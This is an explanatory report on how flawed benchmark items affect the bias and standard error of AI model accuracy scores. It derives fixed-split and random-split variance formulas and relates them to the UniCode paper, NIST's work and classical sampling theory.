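# Standard errors for benchmark accuracy when some test items are flawed: fixed and random splits

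## Benchmark scores, flawed items and standard errors

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI model to measure an ability, such as writing correct programs or solving mathematics problems. In the simplest scheme, the model earns 1 for each item it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and its score is the average. A model that gets 350 of 500 items right scores 0.70, or 70%.

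Another 500 items of the same kind would almost certainly give a slightly different score, through luck in which items came up and in how the model answered them. The standard error measures this scatter. Some items may also be defective because the question has no answer, the answer key is wrong, or the test program rejects correct work. These items still count toward the average, so they pull the score away from the model's accuracy on the good items. They also change the score's scatter, by an amount that depends on whether the number of defective items is fixed or varies randomly from one set of items to the next.

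### From ones and zeros to an interval

Suppose a model succeeds on an item with probability x, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The mean score is x, so the score is 1−x above the mean with probability x and x below it with probability 1−x. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, x(1−x)² + (1−x)x², which simplifies to x(1−x). At x = 0.7 it is 0.21. It peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5 and falls to zero when x is 0 or 1, because the result is then certain.

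The variances of independent results add up, so the sum of n results has variance n·x(1−x). Dividing the sum by n to get the score divides the variance by n², which leaves x(1−x)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. Nobody knows x, so in practice the analyst puts the observed score, written μ̂, in its place:

standard error = √(μ̂(1−μ̂)/n)

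This is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) formula because it treats the items as independent draws from one population. For 350 right answers out of 500, it gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 66% to 74%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent results approximately follows. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular interval. If someone sampled the same population many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, according to *What are confidence intervals?* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

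The coverage of the intervals is how often they contain the true value. It can differ from the stated 95% if items depend on one another or if the standard error does not fit the way the items came about. An interval is conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level. Erring in this direction is safer, but an interval wider than necessary can make it harder to detect a real difference between two models. Coverage is also defined relative to a target, the quantity that the interval is meant to contain, and an interval with good coverage of one quantity can have very poor coverage of another.

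These are textbook statistics, but their use on language models is fairly recent. Miller (2024) made the case for using them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which described a field that printed the highest score in bold and seldom tested whether the lead was statistically significant. Miller recommended reporting the standard error beneath every score, and gave the formula above for items that score 0 or 1. The formula's justification is that the questions are assumed to be a random draw from an unseen, infinite population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper for a wider public, explains that the quantity of interest is therefore the average over all possible questions, and the observed average is only an estimate of it.

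Miller also showed that the i.i.d. formula can greatly understate the standard error when questions are not independent. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions share a passage of text, and a standard error that allows for this was about three times as large as the naive one. Later work has been more explicit about which accuracy is being estimated. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and noted that the two require different calculations.

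*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, though this figure may well come from the same review.

### What makes an item flawed

An item is sound if its result reflects the ability being measured, and flawed if an error in the wording, the answer key or the tests prevents that. Difficulty alone does not make an item flawed, so an item that every model fails can still be sound.

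Programming benchmarks contain some clear examples of flawed items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. For each task, the model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, and tests hidden from the model check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail. In a second task, the description covers one fault, but the tests check repairs for three.

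Flaws can also raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one of the common defects in the related benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair passes.

In question-and-answer benchmarks, the flaw is more often an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. Some of this gain may come from the repair process, which used model answers as supporting evidence and so may have changed a few keys to match what models tend to answer. Still, a gain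 this large suggests that models scored far lower on the flawed questions than they would have on sound ones.

Expert review does not always catch such defects. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them.

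Models can pass flawed items, and their success rates on these items can differ for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI found that its model GPT‑5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

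### The UniCode paper

The effect of flawed items on a standard error is an especially direct question when a machine writes the items. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to alter existing programming problems, to get problems that models could not have memorised. For example, a problem about the longest increasing run of values might become one about the longest non-decreasing run, a small change that breaks the memorised solution. The paper started from 600 seed problems and ended with 492 problems after dropping the ones that every baseline model solved.

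A new problem has no human solution, so the pipeline has to determine the correct outputs. First, a slow program computes answers for small inputs by trying every possibility. The pipeline then removes any faster candidate program whose outputs differ from those answers, and uses the majority answer of the remaining programs for large inputs. If there is no majority, either another language model picks an answer or the pipeline discards the input.

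This is a sensible procedure, but nothing in it guarantees a sound item. Zheng and colleagues tried it on 80 problems from an existing dataset with human solutions, and the generated tests accepted 94.5% of the correct programs and rejected 86.0% of the incorrect ones. The first of these figures appears in the paper's abstract as the "correctness" of the tests. It is easy to misread as the share of sound problems, but it is a rate over submitted programs. (Experts who read 113 of the new problems judged 98.2% of them valid, which is closer to the quantity that matters here.)

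The paper acknowledges that automatic generation cannot be free of error, and Appendix B.5 examines how these errors affect the reported accuracy. The main text relies rather heavily on this appendix as a mathematical proof that the evaluation remains statistically robust. However, the appendix contains a simple probability model whose conclusions depend on its inputs. The 6% share of flawed items in its worked example is just an assumption.

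Some of the appendix's terms may confuse readers. It calls items "reliable" or "unreliable" where this report calls them sound or flawed. Elsewhere in the field, reliability is usually a property of the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a reliable agent partly as one that produces similar results under identical conditions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) also apply the word to models in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, and argue that label errors can hide a model's unreliable behaviour. A model can behave consistently on a flawed item, failing it the same way a hundred times running, and inconsistently on a sound one, succeeding only every other time. The appendix also uses "contamination" for the presence of flawed items, while the rest of the paper uses the word in its more common sense, the leaking of test problems into training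 data.

### Four quantities and an example

The model in the appendix needs only four quantities:

- α, the flawed share, is the proportion of items that are flawed.
- p is the model's success rate on sound items, and usually the thing one would like to know.
- q is its success rate on flawed items (the appendix writes q_e).
- μ is the expected score, μ = (1−α)p + αq. The observed score μ̂ scatters around it.

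The appendix's example uses α = 0.06, p = 0.80 and q = 0.50. A benchmark of 500 items would then have 470 sound items and 30 flawed ones. The expected number of correct answers is 376 on the sound items and 15 on the flawed ones, or 391 in total, so μ is 78.2%, compared with the model's 80% accuracy on sound items.

The difference of 1.8 points is bias, and adding more items of the same quality does not reduce it. More items make the interval more misleading, because it narrows around 78.2%. With 500 items, the usual 95% interval contains 80% in about 84% of repetitions, but with 5,000 items it does so in only about one in eight. In both cases it is a valid interval for μ. Recovering p from μ requires a correction that uses α and q, or at least bounds on them.

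Flawed items affect the scatter in two ways, one of which is through the variance of their own results. A result with success probability 0.5 has variance 0.25, against 0.16 for one with probability 0.8, so each flawed item in this example is noisier than the sound item it replaces. Flawed items could easily be less noisy instead. If the model always failed them, q would be 0 and their results would not vary at all.

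The other route is through their number. With 20 flawed items among the 500 instead of 30, the expected score would be 78.8%, and with 40 it would be 77.6%. If the number changes from one draw of the benchmark to the next, the score moves with it, over and above the luck in the individual answers. (If q happened to equal p, the number would make no difference, and there would be no bias either.)

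Zheng and colleagues distinguish two cases. Under a fixed split, the numbers of sound and flawed items are set in advance, so any new draw of the benchmark would again have exactly 30 flawed items. Under a random split, each item is independently flawed with probability α, so one draw might have 24 flawed items and another 37. This adds a source of variance that the fixed split lacks. They conclude in the appendix that the i.i.d. formula is right for the random split and overestimates the standard error for the fixed one, which would make it a conservative choice there.

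It is not always obvious whether a real benchmark has a fixed or a random split. The appendix associates the fixed split with controlled curation, where someone decides how many items of each kind to include. Nobody decided how many of UniCode's 492 problems would be flawed, which suggests a random split. But the finished list contains a definite number of flawed problems, even if nobody knows it, and that number is the same for every model tested, as in a fixed split.

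## The variance of a score under a fixed and a random split

Whether a split is fixed or random depends on how we define a repetition of the measurement. The split is fixed if every repetition would have the same number of flawed items, and random if that number could vary.

M is the number of flawed items among the n items of a benchmark. Under a fixed split, M equals αn in every repetition, which requires αn to be a whole number. Six per cent of UniCode's 492 problems is 29.52, and Zheng and colleagues tell the reader in a footnote to take the nearest integer. Under a random split, each item is flawed with probability α, independently of the others, so M follows a binomial distribution with mean αn and variance nα(1−α). For 500 items and α = 0.06, the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is about 5.3.

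Under both splits, the AI model succeeds with probability p on every sound item and q on every flawed one, and its results on different items are independent given which items are flawed. The expected score is μ = (1−α)p + αq in both cases, so the choice of split affects only the spread of scores around μ.

### Four ways to build a benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to test a method for finding faulty items, and plants faults in exactly 30 of 500 sound problems. Anyone repeating the experiment to the same design would plant 30 again, so the split is fixed in the strict sense. Few other ways to get a strictly fixed split come to mind, because setting the number of flawed items in advance requires knowing which items are flawed. Curators often set the number of items per topic or difficulty level, but a curator who knew which items were flawed would normally remove them.

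A language model that writes problems and gets 6% of them wrong produces a random split, as long as its errors are independent. UniCode then filtered its problems, dropping those that every baseline model solved and removing as invalid 9 of the 115 that every model failed. If each problem is kept or dropped regardless of the others, those that remain are still independent draws, though with a different α. Dropping the problems that every model solves raises the flawed share, since no model solves an impossible problem, and removing invalid ones lowers it. Independence is more doubtful, because several problems may descend from one seed problem and inherit the same ambiguity, in which case M would vary more than a binomial count.

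A benchmark that will never be redrawn is harder to classify as fixed or random. Everyone who runs SWE-bench Verified gets the same 500 tasks with the same flaws, so if a repetition means running the model again on those tasks, M cannot change. The difficulty of each sound task cannot change either, so even the fixed-split formula overstates the variance for this purpose. But many readers, like Miller, take the score as evidence about tasks of this kind in general. A repetition then means drawing a new set of tasks, and both M and the difficulty of the sound tasks would vary. The same list of tasks can therefore be treated either way, depending on what the interval is meant to estimate.

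The remaining case is a random subsample. Running an agent on a long benchmark can be expensive, so an analyst might pick 500 items at random from a pool of 2,500. The pool contains a fixed number of flawed items, but the number in the sample is random. That number varies less than it would under a random split, because each flawed item the analyst picks leaves fewer in the pool. A subsample therefore falls between a fixed split and a random split, and its exact position is simple to calculate.

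### Deriving the two variances

Take the fixed split first. There are (1−α)n sound items, and the result of each has variance p(1−p). The αn flawed items have variance q(1−q) each. All n results are independent, so their variances add up, and the total number of successes has variance

(1−α)n·p(1−p) + αn·q(1−q).

The score is this number divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

fixed-split variance = [(1−α)p(1−p) + αq(1−q)] / n

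Under the random split, consider a single item before anyone knows whether it is flawed. With probability 1−α it is sound and the model succeeds with probability p, and with probability α it is flawed and the model succeeds with probability q. The overall chance of success is (1−α)p + αq, which is μ. A result that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise has variance μ(1−μ), however many stages of chance produced it. The items are independent of one another here, in their status as well as in the luck of the answers, so the variances again add up:

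random-split variance = μ(1−μ) / n

This is the square of the i.i.d. formula, with the true μ in place of the observed score.

To compare the two, subtract the fixed numerator from the random one. Since p(1−p) = p − p² and q(1−q) = q − q², the fixed numerator is μ − (1−α)p² − αq². The random numerator is μ − μ². The difference is

(1−α)p² + αq² − μ².

Expanding μ² gives (1−α)²p² + 2α(1−α)pq + α²q². After subtraction, the p² terms leave α(1−α)p², the q² terms leave α(1−α)q², and the cross term is −2α(1−α)pq. Together these make a perfect square:

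random-split variance − fixed-split variance = α(1−α)(p−q)² / n

The between-class term, α(1−α)(p−q)², is never negative, so the random split has at least as much variance as the fixed one. Both formulas in the UniCode appendix are therefore correct under its assumptions, and so is its statement about which is larger. The appendix does not give the size of the difference.

### Three explanations of the gap

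The appendix justifies the inequality in half a sentence, by the concavity of x(1−x), whose graph is an arch. If we join the points on the arch at x = q and x = p with a straight line, the line's height at μ is the fixed-split variance per item, because it averages the two points' heights with weights α and 1−α. The arch's height at μ is the random-split variance per item. The arch bulges upward, so the line lies below it everywhere between the two points.

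This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average. Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, used it to explain a more general fact. Among all sets of independent trials with a given average chance of success, the number of successes varies most when the chances are all equal. They report that many authors have found it surprising that a more mixed collection of trials gives a steadier total. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin can give anything from zero to ten heads, but tossing five two-headed coins and five two-tailed coins always gives exactly five.

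The concavity argument also gives the exact gap, because x(1−x) = x − x². The linear term x contributes nothing, since its average equals its value at the average. The gap therefore comes entirely from the x² term, and equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is the variance of a quantity that equals p with probability 1−α and q with probability α. The distance from the mean μ is α|p−q| for p and (1−α)|p−q| for q, and averaging the squared distances with these probabilities again gives α(1−α)(p−q)².

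The law of total variance reaches the same result by a route that shows where the extra scatter comes from. According to this law, the variance of a score is the average variance at each given value of M, plus the variance caused by M itself. With M flawed items, the expected score is p − (M/n)(p−q), so each additional flawed item moves the expected score by (p−q)/n. The second part is therefore (p−q)² × Var(M)/n². The first part is the fixed-split formula, because M is αn on average. This gives a formula for any way of building a benchmark in which M averages αn:

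variance of the score = fixed-split variance + (p−q)² × Var(M) / n²

Var(M) is zero under a fixed split and nα(1−α) under a random split. The random-split value makes the last term equal to the between-class term divided by n. If flaws come in clusters, Var(M) is larger than nα(1−α), and the i.i.d. formula gives too small a variance.

Miller uses the same law but lets question difficulty vary over a range, whereas this analysis has only two rates. He splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the model's answers. With two rates, the first part is exactly the between-class term.

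Correlation between items also explains the gap. When a fixed split of 500 items with 30 flawed ones is shuffled, the first item has a 6% chance (30 in 500) of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance for the next item falls to 5.8% (29 in 499). Each flawed item makes every other item slightly less likely to be flawed, so when more flawed items than expected come early, fewer tend to come later.

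Under a fixed split, the correlation between any two items' status is −1/(n−1), about −0.002 here. This small correlation matters because there are n(n−1) ordered pairs of items. Each pair contributes a covariance of −α(1−α)(p−q)²/(n−1) between the two results, and the sum over all pairs is −nα(1−α)(p−q)². Dividing by n² gives the entire difference between the two variances. Under a random split, the items' status is independent, so a run of flawed items does not make the remaining items less likely to be flawed.

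### A random subsample from a pool

When an analyst picks n items at random from a pool of N, the number of flawed items in the sample has what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution. If the share of flawed items in the pool is α, the variance of M is nα(1−α) × (N−n)/(N−1). Putting this into the general formula gives

variance of the score = [(1−α)p(1−p) + αq(1−q)] / n + (N−n)/(N−1) × α(1−α)(p−q)² / n

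The factor (N−n)/(N−1) is close to 1 when the pool is much larger than the sample, and the split is then practically a random split. When the sample is the whole pool, the factor is zero and the split is fixed. The factor is 0.80 for 500 items out of 2,500 and 0.50 for 500 out of 1,000.

This factor is called the finite population correction in survey statistics. In textbook surveys it multiplies the entire variance, because a survey of people's ages, for example, leaves no uncertainty once it has reached everyone. Here it multiplies only the between-class term, because a model that has attempted every item in the pool could still score differently on a second run.

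The reduction in variance has the same cause as the gap between the two splits. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) cites a proof that every hypergeometric distribution is the distribution of a sum of independent trials with unequal chances of success. The count of flawed items in a subsample is therefore distributed like a score on a mixed set of items, and by the concavity argument it varies less than a binomial count with the same mean.

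### How large the gap is

The appendix's example has α = 0.06, p = 0.80 and q = 0.50. The fixed-split variance per item is 0.94 × 0.16 + 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.1654. Adding the between-class term, 0.06 × 0.94 × 0.09, or about 0.0051, gives a random-split variance of 0.1705. With 500 items, the standard error is 1.82 points under the fixed split and 1.85 points under the random split.

The law of total variance gives the same numbers. Each flawed item lowers the score by 0.06 points on average, and M has a standard deviation of 5.3, so variation in M contributes a standard deviation of about 0.32 points to the score. The squares of standard deviations from independent sources add, so combining 0.32 with 1.82 gives only 1.85.

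The choice of split hardly matters in this example, but the flaws are rather mild. They are rare, and the model still passes half of the flawed items. That pass rate, q = 0.50, is an assumption, and it would not fit the 9 invalid problems that the UniCode team removed, which every model had failed. With q = 0 and the other two values unchanged, the standard errors are 1.73 and 1.93 points, a difference of 11%.

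The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 500 items. Its fifth column is the part of the random-split standard error that comes from variation in the number of flawed items.

| α | p | q | Fixed split | From variation in M | Random split | Random ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 1.85 | 1.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
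| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 | no finite ratio |
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

A flawed share of 30%, as in the second row, is plausible, since Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of the problems in one tier of FrontierMath. In that row the random-split standard error is almost twice the fixed one, and about 73% of the random-split variance comes from variation in the number of flawed items. On a benchmark with a truly fixed split, an analyst using the i.i.d. formula would need 3.7 times as many items to report the same standard error as one using the fixed-split formula.

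The third row describes a very strong model on a benchmark where one item in ten is impossible. The model almost never fails on the sound items, so its score depends almost entirely on the number of impossible items. The standard error is 0.59 points if that number is the same in every draw and 1.44 if it varies. With a subsample of 500 from a pool of 1,000, it would be about 1.10.

When p = 1 and q = 0, the model passes every sound item and fails every flawed one. Under a fixed split, the score is 1−α in every repetition, so its variance is zero. Under a random split, the variance is α(1−α)/n, all of it from M. When p = q, the number of flawed items makes no difference, so the two variances are equal.

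When nobody can pass the flawed items, the comparison reduces to a short formula. Setting q = 0 and dividing one variance by the other gives

random-split variance ÷ fixed-split variance = 1 + αp/(1−p)

The numerator αp is the number of points the model loses to flawed items, and the denominator 1−p is its error rate on sound items. In the third row, the model loses 9.8 points to flawed items and has a 2% error rate on sound ones, so the ratio is 1 + 4.9 = 5.9, and its square root is 2.43.

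The formula also shows that, on an unchanged benchmark, the ratio of the random-split standard error to the fixed-split one rises as models improve. With 10% impossible items, the random-split standard error is 5% larger at p = 0.50, 18% larger at p = 0.80 and 38% larger at p = 0.90. The choice between a fixed and a random split may make no practical difference when a benchmark is new, but it can become the main influence on the standard error once models have nearly mastered the sound items. The ratio does not depend on the number of items, since n cancels.

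Tests that accept any answer have the same effect on the scores of weak models. If one item in ten has such tests and the model can solve only 2% of the sound items, the standard error is again 0.59 points under a fixed split and 1.44 points under a random split, because successes and failures have only swapped places.

### Estimating the variance without labels and with them

Most analysts have a column of ones and zeros and no list of the flawed items, so they will arrive at the i.i.d. formula whether the split was fixed or random. Miller's general formula sums the squared distance of each item's score from the average, then divides by n−1 and by n. For ones and zeros with average μ̂, this gives μ̂(1−μ̂)/(n−1), which is the i.i.d. variance except for the trivial difference of dividing by n−1 instead of n.

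Miller notes that many people prefer to bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing items from the list with replacement and measuring how much the scores vary. This also fails to recover the fixed-split variance, because the number of flawed items varies between resamples. The procedure therefore simulates a random split even if the designer fixed that number.

The column of item scores can't determine the fixed-split standard error, because different benchmarks can produce the same column. Suppose a model gets 391 of 500 items right. The benchmark might have 30 flawed items, with the model answering sound items correctly with probability p = 0.80 and flawed ones with probability q = 0.50. The fixed-split standard error is then 1.82 points. But the same score could also come from a benchmark with 109 impossible items and a model that never fails a sound one, and then the fixed-split standard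 error is zero. The i.i.d. formula gives 1.85 points in both cases, which is correct for a random split.

An analyst with outside estimates of α and q can get further without knowing which particular items are flawed. Since μ − q = (1−α)(p−q), the between-class term can be written in terms of the score as

α(μ−q)² / (1−α)

Subtracting this term from μ̂(1−μ̂), with μ̂ in place of μ, leaves the fixed-split variance per item. In the appendix's example, the subtracted term is 0.06 × 0.282² / 0.94, or 0.0051 as before. The accuracy of the result depends on the two estimates, and when p is close to 1, a small error in α or q can make the remaining variance negative.

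When every item is labeled as sound or flawed, the analyst does not need such guesses. The analyst computes the success rate in each class, p̂ on the sound items and q̂ on the flawed ones, and puts these rates and the actual numbers of items into the fixed-split formula. If the model passes 376 of 470 sound items and 15 of 30 flawed ones, the estimated variance is (470 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.25)/500², which gives a standard error of 1.82 percentage points. Dividing by the class size minus one, as Miller does for the whole list, changes the standard error only in the third decimal place.

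The fixed-split formula is useful mainly when the overall score has to stay comparable with published scores, because someone who knows which items are flawed can leave them out and report 80% on the 470 sound items, with a standard error of 1.85 points. A random split remains random even when the flawed items are labelled. If the generator would have produced 24 or 37 flawed items on another occasion, the standard error of any claim about the generator's problems in general should still include that variation.

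### Fixing the numbers within each topic

Zheng and colleagues extend the fixed split to benchmarks that group their items under tags, such as graph algorithms or dynamic programming. Tag t has a weight w_t, and its own flawed share α_t and success rates p_t and q_t. The weights sum to 1. If the numbers of sound and flawed items under every tag are the same in each draw, the appendix gives

variance = (1/n) × Σ w_t [(1−α_t)p_t(1−p_t) + α_t q_t(1−q_t)]

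where Σ means the sum over all tags. The formula is right if w_t is the share of the items that carry tag t, a condition that the appendix does not spell out. A tag with n_t items contributes w_t² V_t/n_t to the variance of a weighted average, where V_t is the expression in square brackets. This reduces to w_t V_t/n only if n_t = w_t n. An analyst who gives every tag equal weight regardless of its size needs the longer form.

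The formula also requires each item to have exactly one tag. UniCode's pipeline assigned one to three core skills to each problem, so anyone applying the formula would first have to choose a main tag for each problem.

A more realistic arrangement is missing from the appendix. A curator can easily decide to have 50 graph problems, but cannot so easily decide that exactly three of them will be flawed. The number of items per tag is then fixed while the number of flawed items within each tag is random. Each item under tag t succeeds with probability μ_t = (1−α_t)p_t + α_t q_t, and the variance is

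(1/n) × Σ w_t μ_t(1−μ_t)

This variance is larger than the appendix's version by the average of the tags' between-class terms, and smaller than the i.i.d. variance by the spread of the success rates between tags.

The second difference can easily be more important. If a model scores 95% on one half of a 500-item benchmark and 45% on the other, its overall score is 70% and the i.i.d. standard error is 2.05 points. With the two halves fixed at 250 items each, the standard error is 1.72 points, whatever the flaws within them. Differences of this size between groups are not unusual. On UniCode, the best model, o4-mini at its high setting, solved 94.9% of the easy problems and 21.6% of the hard ones.

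Recent work on leaderboards still starts from the i.i.d. assumption, and sometimes checks it by fixing the mix of known groups. The top model on a leaderboard has probably been lucky, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how far its score overstates its ability. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories, the estimate was 1.12 points when they resampled all the tasks as one pool and 1.20 points when they resampled within repositories, which holds the mix roughly constant.

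This quantity depends on the differences between models as well as on the scatter of each score, so unlike a standard error, it does not have to fall when the mix is fixed. The change is small, which suggests that the mix of repositories matters little for that correction. Xu and colleagues warn that other benchmarks could be more sensitive.

### Poisson, Lexis and stratified sampling

None of this mathematics is new. *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models* (2016) credits the variance of a sum of trials with unequal chances to Poisson, in 1837. It credits the rearrangement into a binomial variance minus a correction to a paper of 1993. (Anyone who looks the formula up there should know that its definition of the variance of the chances omits a division by the number of trials.)

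The rearrangement is much older than that. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, from the early twentieth century, derives it for a throw of n dice in groups of fixed size, where the chance of success is the same within a group but differs between groups. Yule adds the variances of the groups, as in the derivation above, and finds that the number of successes has variance npq − nσ², where p is the average chance of success, q is 1−p, and σ² is the variance of the chances among the dice. With two kinds of dice, σ² is the between-class term.

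The German statistician Wilhelm Lexis made the comparison between such schemes into a method. He wanted to know whether figures such as the proportion of boys among births were as stable from year to year as people claimed, and he needed a standard to compare them with. Rietz (1924), in *On Certain Topics in the Mathematical Theory of Statistics*, dates Lexis's theory to 1877 and describes it as based on urns of different compositions.

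Later statisticians named the three possibilities. In a Bernoulli series, the chance of success is the same in every trial. In a Poisson series, as Rietz (2013) defines it in *The Lexis Theory*, a reprinted chapter from his textbook, the chance varies from trial to trial within a set, but every set has the same collection of chances. In a Lexis series, the chance is constant within a set and changes from one set to the next. Yule's *Part III. Theory of sampling*, in the same textbook, compares this to the risk of death, which varies from district to district even for people of the same age and sex.

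A fixed split is a Poisson series with two chances, p and q. A random split is a Bernoulli series, even though the number of flawed items changes from draw to draw, because each item independently has the same overall chance μ. In a Lexis series, the underlying share of flawed items would change between batches, for example if the generator malfunctioned and spoiled a large part of one batch. Scores would then vary more between batches than the i.i.d. formula predicts.

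In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule concludes from these relations that if samples vary more than simple sampling would produce, either the chances differ between the populations behind the samples or the results are positively correlated. If they vary less, one explanation is that the chances differ between sub-classes within each population but stay about the same from one population to the next. This explanation describes a benchmark with a fixed split reasonably well.

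The difference in variance is part of a stronger result. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey, describes a theorem by Hoeffding that, among independent trials with a given expected total, the binomial distribution is the most spread out. For any count at least one below the expected total, a result that low or lower is at least as likely under the binomial as under the others. So under a fixed split, the i.i.d. model overstates both the standard error and the chance of a very low score.

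The survey relates the smaller variance to stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. If the pollster samples each group in proportion to its size, the differences between groups no longer add to the sampling error, and the variance has the same form as that of a fixed split. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* describes this situation without using the name. It warns, in a passage on hair colour, that the simple formula fails when districts differ and every sample takes one person from district A, another from district B, and so on. A pollster can stratify by district because they know people's districts before the sampling starts. To do the same, the builders of a benchmark would need to know in advance which items are flawed.

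In the encyclopedia article *Lexis, Wilhelm*, Heiss calls the Poisson series much less realistic than the other two. Lexis studied social statistics, where nobody holds births or deaths to fixed proportions, and the same seems true of accidental flaws in test items.

In principle, one could check which scheme a generator follows with a quotient Lexis proposed, which compares the variance between samples with the overall variance. The quotient averages 1 for a Bernoulli series, and is smaller for a Poisson series and larger for a Lexis series. For a benchmark with a fixed split, it is the fixed-split variance divided by the random-split variance. According to Heiss, Chuprov later showed that the quotient has a variance of about 2/(k−1) for k samples from a Bernoulli series.

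For the strong model with 10% impossible items, the expected quotient under a fixed split is 0.17, and about 13 batches of 500 items would be enough to put it two standard deviations below 1. For the appendix's example, the expected quotient is 0.97, and the same test would need about 9,000 batches.

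## Repeated attempts, fixed item lists and comparisons between models

The formulas so far use one success rate, p, for all sound items and another, q, for all flawed items. Real success rates vary from item to item. A model may solve one sound problem 19 times out of 20 and another only once in 20, and p is then the average over all sound items. If the model attempts each item once, the formulas still hold, because a sound item drawn at random produces a success with probability p. The variation matters when an analyst runs the model several times or wants an interval for one particular list of items.

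### Fixed split and fixed list

Under a fixed split, each repetition still draws new items within each class. With a fixed item list, every repetition uses the same items, so only the model's answers can change.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). The paper is not about flawed items. The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

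In NIST's example, which uses GPQA-Diamond, the usual standard error gave confidence intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is the natural target when the questions themselves matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and of important open problems. For most other benchmarks, Wang prefers the wider target.

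Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can both differ from p, the accuracy on sound items. Benchmark accuracy includes any flawed items on the list. Generalized accuracy equals μ if the wider population of questions has the same share of flawed items, and it equals p only if that population has none.

### Three sources of variance

Let x be a model's long-run success rate on one particular item. Within each class, x has an average (p or q) and a variance, which is the item variance. A single attempt at the item has variance x(1−x), and the average of this over the class is the attempt variance. If the model attempts every item K times and the analyst averages the results, the score has

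variance = [between-class term + item term + attempt term / K] / n

The between-class term is α(1−α)(p−q)², as before. The item term is the weighted average of the two classes' item variances, with weights 1−α and α. The attempt term is the average of their attempt variances, with the same weights.

For sound items, the item and attempt variances add up to p(1−p), because the average of x(1−x) is p minus the average of x², and the average of x² is p² plus the item variance. The same holds for flawed items, with q in place of p. For K = 1, the last two terms therefore add up to the fixed-split formula from the previous section, and all three add up to μ(1−μ).

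The terms that count depend on the target. Under a random split, each repetition redraws everything, so all three terms of the sum count. A fixed split removes the between-class term. A fixed item list also removes the item term, leaving only the random variation in the model's answers.

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's 500 items are impossible, so α = 0.2 and q = 0. The model passes sound items at an average rate of p = 0.80, with an item variance of 0.10 and an attempt variance of 0.06. The between-class term is 0.16 × 0.64, or 0.1024. The impossible items add nothing to the other two terms, which are 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.080 and 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

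| What stays the same in a repetition | Terms that count | K = 1 | K = 10 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flawed share on average (random split) | all three | 2.15 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| The number of flawed items (fixed split) | item, attempt | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| The items themselves (fixed list) | attempt | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0 |

With one attempt per item, the i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of 2.15 points for every target. This is correct for the first row but more than twice the correct value for the last. NIST found the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond.

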